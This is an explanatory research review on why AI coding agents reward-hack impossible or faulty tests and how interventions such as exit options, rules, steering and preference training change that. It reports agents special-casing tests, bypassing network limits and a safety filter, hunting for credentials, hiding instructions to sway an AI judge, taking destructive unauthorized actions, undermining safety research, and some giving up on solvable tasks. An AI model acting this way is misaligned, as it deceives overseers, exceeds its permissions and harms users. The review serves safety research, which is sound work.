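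Read-only tests would have prevented little of the cheating in the more recent experiments. The agent edited the test file in only 27 of the 467 runs in which Ozer and Nti recorded cheating. In the rest, it changed its own code to satisfy the faulty test. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's first study were also special cases in the agent's code. Developers can't make the solution file read-only, because the agent has to write to it to do the task.

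Internet access is an easier opportunity to cheat to remove. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests models on rebuilding existing programs from scratch. With internet access, the three stronger models were flagged for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code, even though the instructions prohibited it. These rates are rough because the nine AI judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks.

A model may also look for a way around the barrier. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model occasionally got past network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, it responded to an obstacle by gaining more access than it was allowed. These rates are low, but they show the risk of blocking an exploit while leaving the model with a task it can't complete.

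### A permitted way to stop

By default, Zhong and colleagues told models to stop if they found a flawed test, but the software running the experiment didn't let them end the run. It required a fixed number of turns and returned the failed tests after each unsuccessful submission. In a variation, a model could end the run immediately by submitting "flag_for_human_intervention". On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

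The option to flag a task as impossible gave the models an honest way to finish. All the exploits were still available, so the option didn't reduce cheating by removing them. However, flagging a task also ended the run, which removed any later chance to cheat. Some of the reduction could therefore come from shorter runs rather than weaker pressure to pass.

Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Extra attempts may therefore just prolong the failure when a task can't be solved.

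Ozer and Nti tested the effect of letting agents report a problem without ending the run. They instructed agents to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave that test failing and explain the conflict. They also described such a report as an acceptable outcome. Cheating fell to zero in 280 runs across seven models, five of which had cheated in 88% of comparable runs without the instruction. The result was the same whether or not the prompt also described repeated failure and criticism. In 279 of the 280 runs, the agent left the faulty test failing and reported it.

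That instruction combined permission to report with a rule against cheating, but a rule can work by itself. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions: "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." Cheating fell from 22 of 60 impossible tasks to 1, and the model still solved 28 of 30 solvable tasks, compared with 29 before. Telling the model instead that a person would review the work reduced cheating from 22 tasks to 6, as did telling it that the session was recorded. Telling it that an AI would read the transcript to check for cheating or test tampering reduced cheating to 8.

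Instructions against cheating seem less reliable on larger tasks. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop at flawed tests and not to tailor its code to them. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, similar wording reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. Adding an option to stop then lowered it to 9%, so on these tasks the option reduced cheating more than the instruction did.

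| Change | What it mainly alters | Effect on cheating | Effect on solvable tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | Opportunity | Nearly eliminated | Fewer solved |
| Read-only tests | Opportunity | Fell if the model mostly edited tests | Little change |
| Option to stop and call a human | Pressure | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% | Slightly fewer solved |
| Specification first, reporting acceptable | Pressure and rules | 88% to 0% | Not measured |
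| "Do not special-case tests" | Rules | Sonnet 5.5: 37% to 2% | Little change |

These experiments measured behavior, not emotion vectors, so the idea that an exit lowers "desperate" activity is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving a model impossible tasks with or without an exit, and with or without a usable exploit. If the prediction is right, the model should rarely hack when it has an exit, and its "desperate" activity should stay low. With neither an exit nor an exploit, the model couldn't hack, but its "desperate" activity should be high.

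### Cheating before any failure

If pressure builds up through failure, a model should be more likely to cheat after a series of failed tests. Ghosh looked for this pattern in 55 runs with cheating and 305 without, and found no sign of it. When one run of each kind was picked at random, the cheating run had the longer series of failures about 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. Half of the cheats had happened by the model's fourth turn. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs, the model read the test file, found the contradiction and wrote a special case to get around it before running any tests.

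The analysis wasn't planned in advance and covers only Claude models on short problems. It also compares runs that all involved an impossible task, so it can't rule out that impossibility itself creates pressure. A model might represent having no honest way to pass as soon as it reads the tests. Measuring "desperate" activity at that moment would help settle this. In the meantime, developers should make any change before the model sees the task, because it would often be too late once failures have accumulated.

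### Repairing training tasks

Broken tasks do more damage in training, because they can change the model itself. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an impossible task. Ten are hacks that pass and score 1, and the 90 honest attempts score 0. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average, which is 0.1 here. The hacks are 0.9 above the average and the honest attempts are 0.1 below it, so training makes hacking more likely. If the task were solvable, honest solutions could also score 1, and training would make them more likely too.

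Anthropic used signs of negative affect to find some of these tasks while training Mythos Preview. Language models graded the emotional tone of the training transcripts and found negative affect in 3.6% of environments. The main causes were repeated failure, sometimes because the environment was broken, and reasoning that went in circles.

Anthropic also monitored the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers selected features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An automated system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. Researchers then read the most concerning groups.

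This process found a case where the training environment was at fault. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead. As it considered doing so, a feature Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

The workaround was a valid solution, so an ordinary grader would have rewarded it. Anthropic was concerned because the model seemed to represent the missing tool as a restriction and getting around it as wrong, so rewarding the episode could teach it to ignore restrictions more generally. The feature's label is an interpretation, and a single case can't show that anything like guilt affected the decision. The task was worth repairing either way, because with a deletion tool the model could have done what it was asked to do, and training would have had no workaround to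 reward.

Steering would have been a poor response here because reducing the guilt-related feature might have removed the clue that led researchers to the bug, while leaving the bug in place.

Faulty tools and graders cause similar trouble outside training. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos Preview and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. They were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when a bug blocked its work. In a few cases, an AI judge repeatedly rejected an earlier version's work, partly because of an error in the surrounding software, and the model then tried to manipulate the judge with hidden instructions. Fixing the software would have prevented some of those rejections, though others were deserved.

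### Whether a model that needs good conditions is reliable

One objection is that these changes make the task easier without making the model more trustworthy. A model that is honest only when its tests are correct and its tools work may hack as soon as something breaks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, never cheated in 120 runs on Ozer and Nti's short tasks, even under pressure, but it cheated on 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have overestimated its reliability.

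The objection is right about what a low hacking rate proves. Ozer and Nti similarly note that operators can't anticipate every conflict between instructions and tests. Developers should therefore keep some impossible tasks for evaluation and run them without the helpful instructions or the option to stop. Anthropic tests models with and without instructions that discourage hacking, and reports that Mythos Preview hacked less than the company's earlier models in both conditions. In another evaluation, Anthropic asks the model to do something impossible, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The right response is to tell the user that the email doesn't exist, and the hack is to write a new one and forward that.

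Broken tasks are still worth fixing despite this objection. Preventing a hack is useful even if the model would have hacked in worse conditions, just as a student without a phone studies more even if their willpower hasn't improved. Fixing training tasks can also change how the model behaves elsewhere, because training no longer rewards hacks that might become habits.

Developers could also train models on deliberately impossible tasks, so that the models practice being honest in bad conditions instead of only being spared them. The grader can give 0 to any pass and 1 to an accurate report of the problem. If 40 of the 90 honest attempts in the example above had reported the fault, the average score would be 0.4, with the reports 0.6 above it and the hacks 0.4 below.

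Such training would also need plenty of solvable tasks, or the model might learn to declare hard problems impossible. Some of Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview had given up on tasks as too difficult and refused to continue. Even a small rise in false reports could offset the benefit. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tasks are impossible, and an option to stop reduces hacking on those from 54% to 9%, as it did for GPT-5. That prevents nine hacks. If the option also led the model to abandon 1% of the 980 solvable tasks, the developer would lose about ten solutions. The option may still be worthwhile, because developers can see when a task has been abandoned but may mistake a hacked task for a finished one. That depends on how often their tasks are impossible.

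## Directing attention while the task is under way

Developers can't fix every contradictory test or broken tool in advance, and an agent may run into one an hour into a job, when it is too late to change the task. They can still influence what the agent attends to, for example by making it pause, reminding it of its instructions or clearing the record of its failures. The main risk is that whatever calms the agent may also make it less careful.

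A failing agent can attend to at least three kinds of things. *Distraction* means attending to something unrelated, as when a student hums a song in their head during an exam. *Concentration on the feeling* means dwelling on the distress or its cause, and a model that keeps writing "I'm stuck" does something similar. *Concentration on the task* means attending to whatever helps solve the problem honestly, such as the written specification. On average in studies, distraction makes people feel somewhat better and concentrating on the feeling makes them feel worse. Those averages don't cover concentration on the task, because the volunteers usually had no task beyond looking at a film or a picture.

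### When distraction works in people

Theurel and Gentaz (2018), in *The regulation of emotions in adolescents*, describe distraction and reappraisal as two filters. Distraction works early, keeping emotional information from capturing attention, while reappraisal works later, changing the meaning of information that has got through. The psychologist Gal Sheppes and colleagues therefore predicted that distraction would work for both mild and strong emotions, because blocking information early takes little effort. They expected reappraisal to work less well when the emotion is strong, because it has to compete with an emotion that is already developing.

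The studies that Li and colleagues review mostly support this. People tend to choose reappraisal for mildly unpleasant pictures and distraction for very unpleasant ones, even when researchers offer them money to choose differently. In one study, distraction reduced the early brain response more than reappraisal did for intense pictures, but not for mild ones.

In their own experiment, Li and colleagues distracted people by having them solve an equation printed over the picture. With intense pictures, this lowered the average rating of negative feeling from 5.47 to 4.18 on a nine-point scale. Suppression lowered it only to 4.98, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect on the brain was brief, and neither strategy made a reliable difference there from 1.2 seconds after the picture appeared.

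It is unclear how long the relief lasts outside the laboratory. Distraction changes neither the situation nor its meaning, and even on Sheppes's account it can do harm in the long run. An agent that looks back at a failed test will find it still there, unlike a laboratory picture that disappears after a few seconds.

The better strategy also depends on the emotion. Theurel and Gentaz had fifty 14-year-olds look at unpleasant pictures while either reappraising the scene, by telling themselves a more comforting story about it, or searching it for hidden shapes. With threatening pictures, reappraisal reduced bad feelings by 18% and the search by 10%. With pictures of human rights violations and mistreated animals, which adults in a pilot test mostly linked to sadness and pity, the two strategies worked about equally well, with reductions of 9% and 8%.

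The equation experiment is a poor model for a coding agent in one respect, because the agent's task is itself the source of the trouble. People in the experiment could escape the unpleasant picture by concentrating on an unrelated equation. If the agent ignored its failed tests, it would lose the information it needs to fix its code. The human evidence may therefore support a short break during a run of failures, but it gives no reason to ignore them.

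### Calm and destructive actions

The experiment that makes steering look like sedation also provides the best evidence on what a model attends to under different emotion vectors. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview continue real coding sessions from just before a destructive action. These actions were hard to reverse, and the user hadn't authorized them or had explicitly ruled them out. For example, the model had overwritten another developer's work and changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. It tended to push through obstacles when it should have stopped to consult the user.

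For each steered continuation, the researchers recorded whether the model wrote any visible reasoning before acting and whether it did something destructive. They tried a large panel of emotion vectors, sparse autoencoder features and *persona vectors*, which are directions for personality traits. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors | Deliberation when steered toward them | Destructive actions when steered toward them | Activity before destructive actions, without steering |
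| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Careful thinking, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer | Lower |

The last column compares the steps before a destructive action with those before a harmless pause to think. This comparison matches the steering results, so those results probably aren't just an artifact of pushing the model's activations to unusual values.

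Anthropic found the emotional effects somewhat unexpected and suggests comparing them with what happens to people in a bad mood, who ruminate and feel less able to act. Concentrating on a feeling makes people feel worse, but on this account it could also slow them down enough to notice a risk.

Anthropic reports the difference between steering toward a vector and steering away from it, so the steering experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from adding "peaceful" and how much from removing it. Continuing a cut transcript can also mislead. In a related comparison of two Claude models, the size of the difference between them depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. The steering experiment also used an early version of Mythos Preview with more pronounced problems than the final version, which acted destructively only 0.3% of the time in a simulated test.

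### Why calm might help in one case and hurt in the other

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering with "calm" made reward hacking less common. This result and the Mythos Preview result support opposite choices for a developer deciding whether to calm an agent, but they don't contradict each other, since reward hacking and destructive actions are different behaviors. At least four explanations are possible, and they could all be true.

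Cheating on tasks and taking destructive actions may have different causes. Anthropic has some evidence for this from comparing Mythos Preview with its pretrained version, the model before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. Both versions continued transcripts that had been cut off just before misconduct. The later training had increased cheating but modestly reduced destructive actions, which would be surprising if both had the same cause. The comparison is rough, because it is hard to say what counts as natural behavior for a pretrained model in the middle of a coding session.

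The difference plausibly arises because honesty requires a model to give up more on an impossible task, though this is only a conjecture. A model about to delete someone's files can ask permission and then carry on, whereas a model with an impossible task has to accept failure. A state that makes failure seem less urgent should therefore help more there.

The contrast could also come from differences between the models, which is hard to rule out without steering a single model on both kinds of task. However, the contrast seems to exist within Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic saw negative emotion vectors rise before some of its reward hacks, while the same vectors were less active than usual before its destructive actions. That evidence is only correlational, and the hacks are individual cases.

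Calm might also combine patience with a lack of concern, which usually go together in stories about calm people. Patience would help a model accept that it can't pass a test, but a lack of concern would help it delete files without checking whose they are. This is also a conjecture, but the careful-thinking vectors give it some support, because steering toward "cautious" made the model check more without making it frustrated or paranoid. One experiment used "calm" and the other used "peaceful" and "relaxed", but this probably matters less, because vectors for near-synonyms point in almost the same direction, at least in Gemma.

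The explanation with the most direct evidence is that "peaceful" steering stops the model from thinking before it acts. Some invented numbers show how this could be enough. Suppose a model deliberates before 60% of risky steps, and acts destructively 10% of the time when it deliberates and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall rate is:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%

If steering reduces deliberation from 60% to 40% of steps and changes nothing else, the rate of destructive actions rises to 34%. Researchers could test this explanation by making the model deliberate in every continuation. If "peaceful" steering then had no effect on destructive actions, the loss of deliberation would explain the original result.

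Deliberation less clearly protects against reward hacking. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, nearly all the agents that cheated had already recognized in their reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. Some exploits also take thought to find, so a model that deliberates less could hack less even while taking more destructive actions. We can't tell whether "calm" worked this way in Sonnet 4.5 without measuring how much the steered model deliberated.

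Until researchers settle the question, adding "calm" throughout a session would be unwise if the agent can delete files or change live systems. The careful-thinking vectors look like a better candidate, because they reduced destructive actions without adding distress. They would still need testing on impossible tasks, where a more analytical model might just be better at finding loopholes.

### How earlier failures reach the next attempt

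The transcript may explain how "desperate" activity builds up over hundreds of failures even though emotion vectors, as Anthropic found, mostly track the current text. The model processes its failed attempts and complaints again at every step. They influence what it writes next, and the new text raises the activity again. If this explanation is right, briefly lowering the activity would do little, but editing the transcript could have a lasting effect. Several experiments from 2026 test parts of this idea.

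In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in Gemma's replies from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", the rating stayed flat, so being stuck wasn't enough to produce the rise. They then restored the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies behind a placeholder. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies scored 5 or higher, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see what it had written.

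Both the rejections and the model's own reactions therefore contributed. Presenting the whole history in a single message made little difference, which suggests that the content matters rather than the chat format. The researchers also gave several models the start of an extremely frustrated reply to continue, and none recovered consistently. These results fit the inference well, but they concern frustrated wording, not reward hacking.

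In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied behavior closer to reward hacking in the same Gemma model. They gave it either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, such as by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The misbehavior rate was 49% after neutral replies and 65% after rejections. Almost all of the difference came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often after rejections.

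Readings of "frustration" and "desperation" from the model's activations just before it had an opportunity to misbehave helped predict whether it would, even after adjusting for the number of rejections, while frustration visible in its wording did not. But steering toward "desperation" did not reproduce the increase in misbehavior. It lowered misbehavior by 4 points, about as much as steering in a random direction. By contrast, Jhaveri and colleagues cite a rise in reward hacking from 5% to 70% when Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation. Jhaveri and colleagues used only weak steering, so their result is limited evidence against a causal role for desperation. A history of rejection could also affect a model in ways that a single vector doesn't capture.

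Their experiment also included something like a distraction. After a series of rejections, they asked the model an unrelated question about a refrigerator. The frustration in its wording fell almost to zero, but its score on a standard questionnaire about negative feelings was still raised. This resembles the short-lived relief that distraction gives people. It would be more useful to know whether the refrigerator question made the model less likely to open the answer key, which they didn't report.

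The record of failure can also hurt performance. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Agents with more errors in their history succeed less often, but hard tasks could cause both the errors and the lower success rate. The researchers inserted invalid actions and their error messages into the history without changing the simulated house. Three such failures lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by about 6, so most of the loss came from the extra length. Across all the comparisons, the failures themselves lowered the rate by a further 2 to 4 points.

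Deleting two real failures from the history raised success by 14 to 20 points. This is limited evidence for clearing the record, because deletion also shortened the history and the researchers could test it only on runs that already contained failures.

A model's past behavior can also carry over. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures this by adding the probability that a model hallucinates when it has just hallucinated to the probability that it doesn't when it has just avoided hallucinating. If a model hallucinated 30% of the time regardless of what came before, the sum would be 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The average across tests of hallucination, sycophancy and refusal was 1.31, so models tended to repeat their previous behavior.

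Outside testers gave early versions of Mythos Preview transcripts in which the model already appeared to be undermining safety research in small ways. One version actively continued undermining the research in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers saw no instances of Mythos Preview undermining research when they gave it no such history. One reward hack in a transcript may similarly make another more likely.

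### Pauses and reminders

A developer could require an agent to pause before any command that is hard to undo and write down what the user asked for, what the user ruled out and whether the action is reversible. The Mythos Preview experiment supports this, since the model was generally less destructive when it deliberated. However, the model mostly chose when to deliberate and may have done so when the risk was already obvious, and a compulsory pause could become a formality.

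In one of Anthropic's transcripts, being interrupted and recognizing the rule weren't enough to make Mythos Preview stop trying to get around it. A safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then immediately planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. It wrote a script without the setting only after the filter blocked it a second time.

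The wording of a reminder also matters. In one case, Mythos Preview honestly reported that it lacked the login credentials it needed. The user replied, "But you did it before!", which in effect reminded the model of the goal without mentioning any limits. The model started searching a computer's memory for credentials only after this reply.

For a coding agent, "remember that all the tests must pass" would probably be a bad reminder, because it directs attention to the score. A better one would repeat that the specification takes priority and that reporting a contradictory test is acceptable. This kind of instruction can sharply reduce cheating when given at the start. Repeating it after several failures should help if the agent has lost track of it in a long transcript, but not if the agent remembers it and cheats anyway.

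### Starting again without the failures

The most drastic way to redirect attention is to delete the failures and let the agent start again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this can make things worse. The study used six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and measured how likely each was to repeat a failed command after seeing the error message. The change in the command's log-probability has two parts:

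total change = effect of seeing the command in the transcript + effect of learning that it failed

Gumaan separated the effect of seeing the command from the effect of the error message by replacing the message with a neutral acknowledgment. When the models chose among four possible commands, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%, even though the error message should have made repetition less likely. The command's presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect, because models tend to copy text they have been shown.

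Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure altogether was the worst option. It produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the usual transcript, because a model that always chooses its most likely action will make the same choice again in the same context.

Larger models usually have some randomness in their output, so they may try something different after a restart. On an impossible task, though, they would face the same faulty test. If the transcript carries the failures forward, "desperate" activity should drop after a restart and then climb again. A restart also wouldn't help when a model cheats as soon as it reads the tests, as some of the Claude models in Ghosh's study did. And it would erase the evidence the agent needs to report that the test is wrong.

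A factual summary might avoid these problems. After five failed attempts at the prime-number task, the software could replace the transcript with a note such as "Five solutions passed every test except the one for `is_prime(7)`, which expects false." This would remove the failed code and any complaints but keep the information the agent needs to recognize the faulty test.

None of these experiments cleared a record of failures and then measured reward hacking. Researchers could do this by letting a model fail five times on an impossible task and then continuing from four versions of the transcript: the original, a blank one, the factual summary, and one with the failures replaced by neutral text. The neutral version should be as long as the original, since Wang and colleagues found that length alone affects performance. The summary needs a second version that gives only the number of failures,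 because pointing out the faulty test also changes what the failures mean. If the failures affect the model through the transcript, the original should lead to the most hacking and the highest "desperate" activity over the next few steps.

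## Changing what failure means to the model

If a summary of an agent's failures identifies a faulty test, the agent can blame the test instead of its own code. This reappraisal of the failures could lead the agent to conclude either that failing the task is acceptable or that cheating on it is.

A student who runs out of time in an exam might think "the exam is too long for everybody, so I can leave the rest blank" or "everybody copies, so I can copy too." Both thoughts may be equally calming, but only the first leads the student to act honestly. The first reappraisal, called *accepting failure* below, may remove a model's motive to hack. The second, called *accepting the cheat*, may make the hack seem permissible.

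### Why a calmer model may not be more honest

Suppose an agent with an impossible task rates how bad it would be to report failure and how bad it would be to cheat, each from 0 to 10, and picks the option with the lower rating. Suppose also that its distress equals that lower rating, so it is most distressed when both options look bad.

| | Badness of failing | Badness of cheating | What the agent does | Distress |
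| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 8 | 6 | Cheats | 6 |
| Accepting failure | 2 | 6 | Reports failure | 2 |
| Accepting the cheat | 8 | 1 | Cheats | 1 |

Accepting the cheat leaves the agent with the least distress, so a developer who judged interventions only by "desperate" activity would choose the wrong one. The numbers are invented, and real models may not weigh their options like this. But something similar may have happened when Claude Mythos Preview worked on the unprovable inequality. Its "desperate" activity fell once it settled on a trivial case that it could present as a proof.

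Prompts can target either reappraisal. Ozer and Nti encouraged agents to accept failure by telling them that reporting a contradictory test was an acceptable outcome, although the same instruction also gave the specification priority over the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes prompts that encourage accepting the cheat without making failure more acceptable. One asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps the developers understand their training environments, and calls hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Another makes passing the grading script the model's only goal.

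If accepting failure reduces hacking, making failure look worse should increase it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three puzzle games, including Wordle. The models could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug in the game's code. Some prompts only told the model to win. Others promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing, or warned that the model would be replaced if it lost. Across five models, the higher stakes made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less. Prompts that prohibited hacking reduced it in all five models, though not to zero.

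These results are evidence against the idea that models hack because failure seems terrible. They also fit Ozer and Nti's finding that a shutdown threat didn't increase cheating. How acceptable cheating seems may matter more, since the prohibition had the clearer effect. However, the models may not have believed the threats, or may have taken them as a sign that someone was watching. Threats also differ from permission to report a problem, because permission gives the model an honest way to finish. Accepting failure may therefore still help, but the experiment makes that less safe to assume.

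### Excuses for breaking rules

People often persuade themselves that it is acceptable to cheat. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people switch off their moral standards so they can do wrong without condemning themselves, such as giving the act a harmless name or blaming whoever ordered it.

In 1957, the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza similarly argued that most offenders accept society's rules but use excuses to suspend them before breaking them. They called these excuses *techniques of neutralization* and listed five. The invented examples below show how each might sound from a coding agent about to special-case a faulty test.

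| Technique | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | "The test leaves me no choice." |
| Denying injury | "Nobody will ever call this function with 7." |
| Denying the victim | "Anyone who writes a test this bad deserves broken code." |
| Condemning the critics | "The graders cheat on their own benchmarks." |
| Appealing to a higher loyalty | "The team needs a passing build today." |

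Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the test suite appears to pass, and looked for these techniques in their answers. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When the prompt told them to take on human impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. Answers that chose a shortcut contained neutralization techniques at 146 times the rate of answers that rejected it.

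This difference is large, but it is weak evidence that excuses lead to cheating. A shortcut needs justifying, so excuses would appear in an answer that takes one even if they played no part in the choice. Also, nearly all the shortcuts came from models imitating a stressed person, and the excuses may have been part of the imitation. The evidence on people is similarly limited. Ozer and Nti cite a review of five decades of research, which concluded that excuses are common among offenders but that their causal role is still debated.

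A model can also cheat without endorsing cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol chose no shortcuts in the dilemmas but cheated in most of its runs on the impossible coding tasks. Asking a model whether a cheat is acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will cheat.

### Reassuring a distressed model

Soligo and colleagues' work on Gemma is the most detailed attempt to change how a model responds to failure. They tested nine models with repeated rejection and counted a frustration score of 5 or more out of 10 as high. Gemma 3 27B reached that level in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

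The difference seems to come from the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration, but assistant training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the models were given the neutral opening of a reply to a number puzzle and continued it, the Gemma assistant expressed high frustration 6% of the time, pretrained Gemma did so 2% of the time, and the Qwen and OLMo assistants never did.

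Soligo and colleagues first tried reassurance. Before an impossible number puzzle, they told Gemma that it was naturally calm and didn't take tricky puzzles personally. After each rejection, they added that finding a solution and proving that none exists "are wins". This reduced the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations. But 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more, a higher share than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached without reassurance.

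The message about wins encourages the model to accept failure, whereas saying the model is calm is closer to telling it how to react. The experiment used both, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

#### Imitation and preference training

The researchers then tried to train Gemma to stay calm without the reassuring text. They collected 650 of its calmest replies, deleted that text from the prompts, and trained Gemma to imitate the replies, along with 500 ordinary examples to preserve its general abilities. This did not reduce frustration, even on the same kind of puzzle.

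A second set of examples came closer to pure acceptance of failure. They were written in the voice of a teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible and treats a proof of impossibility as a success. Training on them made Gemma slightly *more* frustrated.

Part of the reason may be that imitation made Gemma wordier. On one group of puzzles, its average reply grew from 447 words to 836 after training on the calm examples, and to 1,074 after training on the teacher. A larger share of each reply was also prose instead of numbers, which left more room for emotional language. So the result shows that imitating someone who accepts failure doesn't always make a model calm, but not that accepting failure is unhelpful.

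Preference training worked much better. Soligo and colleagues made 280 pairs of replies to the same puzzles, each with one calm reply and one frustrated reply from the same point in a conversation. They used a method called direct preference optimization, which trains the model to increase this ratio:

(probability of the calm reply now / before) ÷ (probability of the frustrated reply now / before)

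If the calm reply becomes twice as likely as before and the frustrated one a quarter as likely, the ratio of these changes is 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8. Imitation only makes the calm reply more likely, whereas this method can also directly make the frustrated one less likely.

Across all the evaluations, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Gemma's replies also became calmer on factual questions and everyday requests, although all the training pairs were about number puzzles. Its scores on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning didn't fall, so it probably hadn't just learned to give up on hard problems.

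It is less clear that Gemma learned to see failure differently. About two-thirds of the frustrated replies in the pairs scored only 3, so the contrast was often mild. One preferred reply, with a frustration score of 0, still included "I feel terrible" and a promise to either solve the puzzle or prove it impossible. The pairs may have taught Gemma to respond to failure more calmly at least as much as they gave it a reason to accept failure.

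#### Checks for hidden distress

Rewarding calm replies could also teach a model to hide its distress. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

The researchers first tested which layers the training had to change. Training only layers 30 to 35 of Gemma worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training only the layers from 40 onward didn't reduce frustration effectively. The last layers are closest to the model's choice of words, so changing them should have been enough if Gemma had learned only to avoid emotional words. The training therefore seems to act on something earlier than the final choice of words.

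They also looked for signs of emotion inside the model, using about 1,200 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that describe anger, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise or joy. At each layer, they measured how strongly the activations favored those tokens, relative to ordinary conversations. Both versions of Gemma processed the same frustrated conversation, which the original had written. In the original, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. In the retrained version, average anger and sadness never exceeded 0.2.

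Because both models process the same conversation, the retrained model's lower readings can't just reflect calmer text. But the method detects emotion only through the words the activations favor, so it could miss a state that leaves the wording calm, as "desperate" steering sometimes did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layer experiment is also indirect evidence, since the middle layers could represent a plan to sound calm. The checks are decent evidence that Gemma's distress fell, but they might not work on a model that is better at hiding it.

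#### What the training didn't fix

When the retrained Gemma had to continue an extremely frustrated reply, high frustration persisted in 38% of the continuations, which is lower than for the original Gemma assistant but about the same as for the pretrained model. The training prevented most spirals into distress but didn't teach the model to recover from them. People similarly find reappraisal harder once an emotion is strong. Such training is therefore unlikely to help an agent that has already failed hundreds of times during a task.

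More importantly, the study measured distress but not reward hacking. Jhaveri and colleagues found that visible frustration didn't predict whether the same Gemma model would misbehave, so removing it might leave the misbehavior unchanged. Running the retrained Gemma on their answer-key test would be an easy way to check. If it opened the key less often after rejections than the original model did, that would be evidence that distress contributes to misbehavior.

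### Telling a model that hacking is allowed

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, or even asks for it, and leaves that instruction out when people use the model. The main purpose is to stop reward hacking from leading to other kinds of misbehavior.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a problem that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025. Models that learned to hack coding tasks during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, later misbehaved in other settings. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Later safety training removed this misbehavior from ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents.

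When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompts saying that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack. But their wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports. The paper also notes that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think asking a model to reward hack works by breaking the association between cheating and bad character. In the text that models learn from, characters who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, so rewarding a model for cheating may push it toward being that kind of character. If the developer has asked for the hack, the model is following instructions, and hacking no longer implies that its character is bad.

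This counts as accepting the cheat because it changes what hacking means to the model but not what failure means. The model has as much reason to pass the tests as before and one less reason not to hack them, so it is unsurprising that hacking continued. The drop in wider misbehavior is harder to reconcile with the research on excuses, which might suggest that an excuse for one offense makes others easier. The difference may be that a person who makes an excuse is breaking a rule that still applies, whereas here the developer has waived the rule.

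#### Attempts to repeat the result

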